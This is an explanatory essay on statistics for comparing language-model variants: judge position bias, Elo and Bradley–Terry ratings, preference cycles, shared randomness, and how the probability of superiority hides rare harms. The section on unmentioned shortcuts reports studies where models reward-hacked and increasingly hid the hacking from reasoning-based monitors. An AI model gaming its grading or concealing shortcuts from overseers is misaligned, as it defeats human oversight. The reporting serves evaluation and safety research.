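The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair twice, in both orders. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, did this to test whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared models with and without safety training on harmless prompts that look risky, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Their procedure has four steps:

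1. GPT-5-mini compares the two answers and gives a verdict on a five-point scale, which includes a tie.
2. It compares them again with their positions swapped.
3. The researchers convert both verdicts to numbers and average them, which gives one score per prompt.
4. They average the scores over all prompts to get the win rate.

In the earlier example, averaging over both orders gives A a win rate of 66%. This removes the advantage from position, but 66% is still closer to 50% than the 70% the judge gives when it reads the answers properly, because swapping the order doesn't recover the lost verdicts.

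Han and Kim also showed every pair in both orders but called the result a tie unless the same answer won both times. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore counts as 0.5, whereas simple averaging would give 0.75. Not every changed verdict is due to the order, because most judges also varied when they repeated the same comparison. The exception, Flash-Lite, gave the same result in every repeat, so its 14% probably comes almost entirely from the order.

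Yoon and colleagues weight verdicts when converting them to numbers, so their win rate is an average score, not a count of wins. For example, suppose a "much better" verdict counts as three "slightly better" ones. A variant that wins 60 prompts narrowly and loses 40 decisively then has a win rate of 60/(60 + 120) = 33%, even though it won 60% of the prompts.

Their judge agreed well with people. A native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs, and when neither the person nor the judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The judges agreed with Arena votes far less often, so agreement in one kind of comparison doesn't guarantee it in another. The gap may be because the differences here were often obvious, as when one model refused a harmless request and the other answered it.

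Answer length also has a large effect. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on accuracy. Yet every system, including GPT-5.5, had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer one. The physicians may have mistaken length for accuracy, or the longer answers may have been better. Either way, a variant could raise its win rate by writing more.

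### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

With many models, a full table of win rates is hard to read, and some pairs may never have met. Rating systems therefore give each model one number and predict every win rate from the gap between two numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the predicted win rate is 1/1.56 ≈ 64%. Each additional 400 points in the gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

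| Rating gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating changes nothing. If ties count as half a win, the 64% includes them, so with 40% ties it would mean 44% wins and 16% losses.

The Elo system, used in chess, updates ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses the same relationship between rating gaps and win rates but fits all the results at once. Arena's *FAQ* states that its leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry and counts only votes that users cast before they see the models' names.

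LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the website's open-source ranking software, includes a sample leaderboard with small differences at the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124 points, and its March 2025 preview version was second with 1,098. With a gap of 26 points, the predicted win rate for the newer version is 54%, and the 95% interval is about 51% to 56% if the errors in the two ratings are independent. The model in tenth place, 63 points behind the leader, would still win about 41% of their comparisons.

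A few votes can therefore decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of an older Arena dataset, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the user had preferred a much weaker model's answer.

Arena also adjusts its ratings for some of the judge effects described above. Its "style control" estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that influence. The adjusted rating predicts how often a model would win if its answers resembled its opponent's in length and formatting, not how often it actually wins. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in May 2026 that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both. Arena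 dropped style control for web search in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

### Ratings for two versions of one model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per AI model is enough to determine the win rate between any two. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 4 to 1 against C, a win rate of 80%, whatever the three models are like.

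Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. To measure the pattern, they added a multiplier k to the model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = k × (s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the ratings on a different scale, and k is 1 for unrelated models. For versions of the same model, k was 1.37, which raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For different sizes from the same generation, k was 1.26. A smaller set of newer votes gave lower, less certain values that were still above 1.

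This is probably because two versions of a model tend to write similar answers, so much of what would make a voter like or dislike them cancels out, as item difficulty does in a paired comparison. Versions of the same model also tie more often than unrelated models do, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. If ties count as half wins, as on Arena, k for versions falls to 1.19.

A team that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two versions directly instead of subtracting their ratings. The effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters less for someone choosing among models from different companies.

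### When preferences run in a circle

Even accurate win rates may not produce a ranking. Suppose three variants get these scores on three items:

| Variant | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If we compare every score of one variant with every score of another, A beats B in five of the nine pairs. A's 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's scores. B also beats C, and C beats A, in five of nine pairs. Each variant beats the next with a probability of 5/9, or about 56%, so none is the best.

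Cohen's d is zero for every pair, because the means are equal. It can never favour A over B, B over C and C over A, because it always favours the variant with the higher mean. The probability of superiority also favours the variant with the higher mean when scores are pass-or-fail or independent and normal, so it can't produce such a cycle in those cases either.

Head-to-head comparisons on the same prompts can produce stronger cycles. Suppose a judge ranks three systems' answers, from best to worst, A, B, C on a coding prompt, B, C, A on a writing prompt, and C, A, B on a maths prompt. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts.

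A rating system still has to rank the variants, and the ranking depends on which comparisons it receives. If all three variants in the table meet equally often, they get the same rating, and every predicted win rate is 50% instead of 56% or 44%. If A never meets C, A ranks first and C last. The Bradley–Terry model then multiplies the odds of A beating B and B beating C, 5/4 × 5/4, and predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, but the true figure is 44%.

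Adding a model can also break the tie, even though the original variants haven't changed. If someone enters an exact copy of B, A's average win rate against its three opponents rises to 52%, B's stays at 50% and C's falls to 48%.

There is some evidence of circles among language models, but they seem to be weak. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models and estimated that 4.2% of the pattern in the win rates was circular. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, so the difference is small, though statistically significant. In another Arena dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the preferences as a whole did not fit a single consistent order. So there can be a clear winner even when the models below it can't be ranked. Bakshi and colleagues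 found that statistical models designed to capture circular preferences predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary ratings.

University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems. One test was whether a model that beats B is ranked above every model that B beats. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. But if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no ranking can pass this test, so a team with three or four variants should look at individual win rates as well as the ratings.

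### Sharing randomness between models

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may win a comparison by chance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose coupled generation, in which both models use the same random numbers. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and take the token with the highest total. When the random numbers are the same, the models choose the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities.

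Their example has three models and two equally common types of prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, first type | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of a right answer, second type | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 69% | 69.5% |
| Average win rate, separate randomness | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
| Average win rate, shared randomness | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

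With separate randomness, Model 3 has the highest win rate and Model 1, the most accurate, has the lowest. With shared randomness, the win rates rank the models in order of accuracy. More data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because these are exact probabilities, not estimates.

The reversal depends on how the example treats ties. Its win rates count only outright wins, and Model 1 ties often on the second type because it is always right and its opponents usually are too. If ties count as half, the average win rates are 50.4% for Model 1, 49.6% for Model 2 and 50.0% for Model 3, whether randomness is shared or separate. As with pairing pass-or-fail items, sharing randomness here only turns equal numbers of wins and losses into ties. When answers can be good, fair or poor, sharing randomness can change even the win rate that counts ties as half, because that rate depends on which scores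 are paired in each comparison.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues then compared six Llama models on 500 real user questions, ten times each, with GPT-4o as the judge. Two were an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it. With separate randomness, their average win rates were 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to tell apart, so they shared first place. With shared randomness, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. The order of the other four stayed the same. These win rates leave out ties, which rose from about 37% to 39% of all comparisons.

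On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, sharing randomness gave the same precision with up to 40% fewer samples. The method works best for similar models that use the same set of tokens, such as a model and a compressed or further-trained version of it. It requires control over the random numbers, so an outside evaluator usually can't apply it to models available only through a company's interface.

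## Which important differences does it hide?

The probability of superiority stays close to 0.5 when both variants rarely fail, even if one fails ten times as often as the other. It also doesn't measure how large each win or loss is, and once one variant wins every pairing, it stays at its maximum even if the gap widens. Cohen's d usually reflects the size of wins and wide gaps better, but it also makes differences in rare failures look negligible. These differences are easier to see in failure counts, raw score gaps and the scores of the worst items.

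### A third fewer errors

As explained earlier, the probability for pass-or-fail items is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two pass rates.

Suppose a new version of a support assistant resolves 90% of requests and the old one resolves 85%. The probability of superiority is 0.525, close to the 0.5 that would mean no difference, even though failures fall by a third, from 15 in 100 requests to 10. If the company receives 10,000 requests a day, the new version leaves 500 fewer unresolved.

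Any two pass rates that are five points apart give the same 0.525:

| Pass rates | Failures per 100 items | Change in failures | Probability of superiority | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 50 and 45 | 10% fewer | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 85% and 90% | 15 and 10 | 33% fewer | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| 94% and 99% | 6 and 1 | 83% fewer | 0.525 | 0.27 |

Cohen's d does somewhat better than the probability of superiority. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail scores shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, so the same five-point gain gives a larger d there. But by Cohen's labels, even a gain from 94% to 99%, which removes 83% of failures, is only a "small" effect.

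Readers can recover the raw difference in pass rates from the probability of superiority, since doubling 0.525 and subtracting 1 gives 0.05, or five percentage points. But the probability doesn't include the starting pass rate, so readers can't tell whether five points is a tenth of all failures or most of them. Reporting both failure rates, or their ratio, would show this.

### Rare harms

The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose one variant gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and another to 1%. The probability that the safer variant wins a random pairing, with ties counted as half, is 0.5 + 0.009/2 = 0.5045. Over a million prompts, the safer variant would give 1,000 harmful answers and the other 10,000.

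Nearly 99% of the random pairings are ties in which neither answer is harmful, and counting each tie as half a win pulls the probability of superiority towards 0.5. If ties are left out, the safer variant wins 91% of the remaining pairings. That figure reflects the tenfold difference in harm rates but hides how rare the harm is, because rates of 0.0001% and 0.001% would also give 91%.

Cohen's d for these rates is 0.12, well below "small". Cohen also proposed a measure specifically for comparing two proportions, known as Cohen's h:

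h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Cohen's h uses the arcsine because a measured rate is more precise near 0% or 100% than near 50%. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.6 points at a rate of 50% but only 0.3 points at 1%. After the transformation, the standard error is about the same at every rate, so two gaps with the same h are about equally easy to detect. A 0.9-point gap gives an h of 0.02 between 50% and 50.9%, but 0.14 between 0.1% and 1%.

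Cohen's h therefore reacts more strongly to rare harms, but 0.14 is still below 0.2, where "small" begins. In fact, none of the three measures can register a rare harm as even a small effect. The table compares a harmful variant with one that never causes harm:

| Measure | Where "small" begins | Lowest harm rate that counts as "small" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority | 0.56 | 12% |
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 2% |
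| Cohen's h | 0.2 | 1% |

A team that treats any effect below "small" as negligible would accept a rise in harmful answers from zero to nine per 1,000, whichever of these measures it used.

The labels can also mislead when failures are less rare than this. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models still answer correctly when a question contains typos, different wording or an irrelevant passage. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model Flan-UL2 answered 97% of the original questions correctly and 95% of the altered ones. The probability that it does better on an altered question than on an original one is 0.49. The researchers divide h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, and their value here is −0.04, which is below the threshold of about 0.064 for a "small" effect on that scale. But the error rate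 rose from about 3% to about 5%, an increase of roughly two-thirds. The published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 100%.

The risk ratio, one failure rate divided by the other, shows such differences most directly. For harm rates of 0.1% and 1%, it is 10. But estimating it precisely takes a lot of data. If the variants give 1 and 10 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts each, the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.3 to 78. With only 200 prompts each, the worse variant would give no harmful answers in 13% of tests. A report on rare harms should therefore give the counts as well as the ratio.

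### Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can sometimes catch it by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned hacking less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

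For these shares, the pass-or-fail formula gives a probability of superiority of 0.5 + 0.252/2 = 0.626, which is "small" by Vargha and Delaney's thresholds. Cohen's d is 0.62 and Cohen's h is 0.61, both "medium". The larger share is 3.25 times the smaller.

The 0.626 hides how often the model hacked, because the percentages behind it are shares of reward hacks, not of answers. In Google's wording, 11.2% of reward hacks "happened silently" at the beginning of training, and 36.4% did at the end. The 0.626 therefore compares a random hack from the end of training with a random hack from the beginning.

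The quoted passage also states that features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, silent hacks became 1.26 × 3.25 ≈ 4.1 times as common among all answers. The probability of superiority for all answers depends on how common hacking was to begin with. Here are three possible starting points:

| Answers with a hack at the start | Silent hacks per 1,000 answers, start | Silent hacks per 1,000 answers, end | Probability of superiority | Risk ratio |
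|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 4.6 | 0.502 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 11 | 46 | 0.517 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 56 | 229 | 0.587 | 4.1 |

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random answer from the end contains a silent hack and a random answer from the beginning doesn't, plus half the chance of a tie. The same change in the model's behaviour could therefore appear as 0.626, 0.587 or 0.502, depending on the denominator and the starting rate.

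The factor of 4.1 is rough because the 26% covers signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks. The run was also small and wasn't for a production model. A comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning gives some support to the main finding. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout.

The probability of superiority is much more informative when misbehaviour is common than when it is rare. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models to reward hack on tasks where this caused only minor harm. After this training, their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the rates may not carry over to real use. The probability of superiority for this change is 0.75, which is "large", and the risk ratio is 2.8. If the rates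 had been 0.28% and 0.78%, the risk ratio would be the same, but the probability of superiority would be 0.5025.

### Small wins and large losses

The probability of superiority counts a win by one point the same as a win by 50. Suppose a new variant beats the old one by 1 point on 60% of items and loses by 10 points on the other 40%. Its paired probability is 0.60, yet its average score is lower:

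0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points

With wins and losses of these sizes, it would have to win 91% of items just to match the old variant's average.

Cohen's d at least has the right sign, because it is based on the averages. The standard deviation of the differences is 5.4 points, so the paired d is −3.4/5.4 ≈ −0.63. Converting this to a probability by assuming normally distributed differences would give 0.26 instead of 0.60. A large gap between the two probabilities suggests that a few big differences account for the average.

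The probability can also hide an advantage. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AILBoost, which trains agents to imitate an expert's demonstrations. Most such methods train one agent, while AILBoost builds a weighted collection of agents. The researchers compared it with an older method, DAC, on five simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or stand, with three training runs each.

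Following the advice of Agarwal and colleagues, Chang and colleagues reported the probability of improvement averaged over the tasks. AILBoost had only about a 50% chance of beating DAC, but its average score and its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) were significantly higher. Chang and colleagues explain that the probability doesn't account for the size of the improvement.

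An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the runs on one task have these scores, where 1 is the expert's level:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILBoost | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DAC | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

AILBoost wins all three pairings with DAC's failed run, wins one more and ties one, so it scores 4.5 out of nine and the probability of superiority is exactly 0.50. But its mean is 0.21 higher because none of its runs failed, and d is about 0.77. For someone who can train only once, avoiding a one-in-three chance of failure is probably worth more than a gain of 0.01 in a good run.

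The published figure is also imprecise. For two equally good methods with three runs on each of five tasks, the estimated average probability of superiority has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. An estimate of 50% is therefore consistent with AILBoost winning 70% of pairings, and noise may explain part of the conflict between the measures. The bootstrap intervals for the average scores are also doubtful with only three runs per task.

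Neither d nor the average is enough when a variant is slightly better most of the time and disastrous on rare occasions. Suppose the old support assistant's scores are normal with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The new one's scores are one point higher on average in 99% of conversations, with the same spread, but it scores 0 in the other 1%, perhaps because it gives out another customer's address. These are the results:

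| Measure | Old assistant | New assistant | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70.0 | 70.3 | New |
| Cohen's d | | 0.04 | New, barely |
| Probability of superiority | 0.45 | 0.55 | New |
| Conversations scoring below 50 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Old |
| Average of the worst 1% of conversations | 57 | 0 | Old |

All three overall measures favour the new assistant. The disasters show up only in the lower tail of the distribution. A team can examine the tail by counting the scores below a limit, averaging the worst 1% or comparing a low quantile, such as the score that 99.5% of conversations exceed. That score is 57 for the old assistant and 0 for the new one. A plot of all the scores would also show the cluster at 0 if the sample is large enough to include some of the disasters.

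Estimating the tail of a distribution takes more data than estimating its average. If 1% of conversations are disasters, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

### When one variant always wins

The probability of superiority is 1 whenever every score of one variant is higher than every score of the other, however large the gap between them. For example, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of problems on average at temperature zero, and every run at its usual temperature did better. The probability would still be 1 if it had solved only 10% at temperature zero, or none.

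The probability of superiority can hide a shrinking lead when a team tracks several versions against the same baseline. Suppose one version leads the baseline by 30 points and the next leads it by 15. If neither version's scores overlap with the baseline's, both have a probability of superiority of 1, even though the lead has halved.

With few runs, the estimate reaches 1 long before the distributions stop overlapping. For normal scores with equal spread, three runs of each variant give these results:

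| True Cohen's d | True probability of superiority | Chance that one variant wins all nine pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 89% |

An estimate of 1 from three runs therefore can't distinguish a variant that wins 92% of pairings from one that practically always wins.

Cohen's d keeps growing with the gap, but it becomes erratic when scores are tightly bunched, as in the word-list experiment. Suppose the old support assistant takes 22 seconds to answer on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. One candidate takes 16.5 seconds, also with a standard deviation of 1 second, and another takes 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability of superiority over the old assistant is practically 1 for both candidates. The second candidate saves 19.5 seconds and the first saves 5.5, so the second saves about 3.5 times as much. But its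 d is nearly five times as large, 26 against 5.5, because its times also vary less.

A difference in seconds is easier to interpret than either the probability of superiority or Cohen's d. For quantities such as cost, where ratios matter more than differences, it is clearer to say that one agent costs eleven times as much as another.

### Would any single number do better?

A defender of the probability of superiority could fairly reply that no single number can serve all these purposes, since every alternative mentioned here also leaves something out. The probability of superiority measures how often one variant beats the other. A reader who wants to know by how much, or how bad the worst cases are, needs a different measure.

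A risk ratio of 10 can mean that a harm becomes more common by nine in 1,000 or by nine in a million. A raw difference of five points can mean that failures fall by 10% or by 83%. An average of the worst 1% of conversations doesn't measure the other 99%.

Ratios also depend on which outcome they describe and on the direction of the change. When the support assistant's pass rate rises from 85% to 90%, it has 6% more successes and 33% fewer failures. Ackerman and colleagues make a similar criticism of a common measure of robustness, the percentage by which a score drops. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. The measure is undefined if the original score is zero, and leaving out those questions can bias the average. The risk ratio is also undefined when the rate it divides by is zero. This can happen by chance, since a variant that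 causes harm in 0.1% of answers has a 37% chance of causing none in a test of 1,000 prompts.

Cohen's h avoids both problems. For proportions of 0.8 and 0.1, it is 1.57 in one direction and −1.57 in the other, and it is defined when a proportion is zero. But few readers could say what a difference of 1.57 between two arcsines means for the people who use the model.

A single result can therefore look quite different depending on the number that a report chooses. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment by Google DeepMind in which users gave AI agents plausible but wrong suggestions for solving a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks in a computer's command line, fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. All of the following are accurate:

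- The pass rate fell by 31.4 percentage points.
- The agent completed 46.7% fewer tasks.
- It failed almost twice as often.
- With ties counted as half, a random attempt without the bad advice beats a random attempt with it 65.7% of the time.

Someone who knows both pass rates can work out the other figures, at least approximately, but no one can recover the pass rates from just one of the four statements.

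The reply is weaker for rare harms. When a variant wins every pairing, readers can see from the probability of 1 that the difference is large, and they can ask how large. A probability of 0.5045 gives them no reason to ask, because a harmless change in prompt wording could easily produce the same value. Yet the tenfold increase in harmful answers behind it may matter more to a team deciding whether to release a model than every other result in the evaluation.
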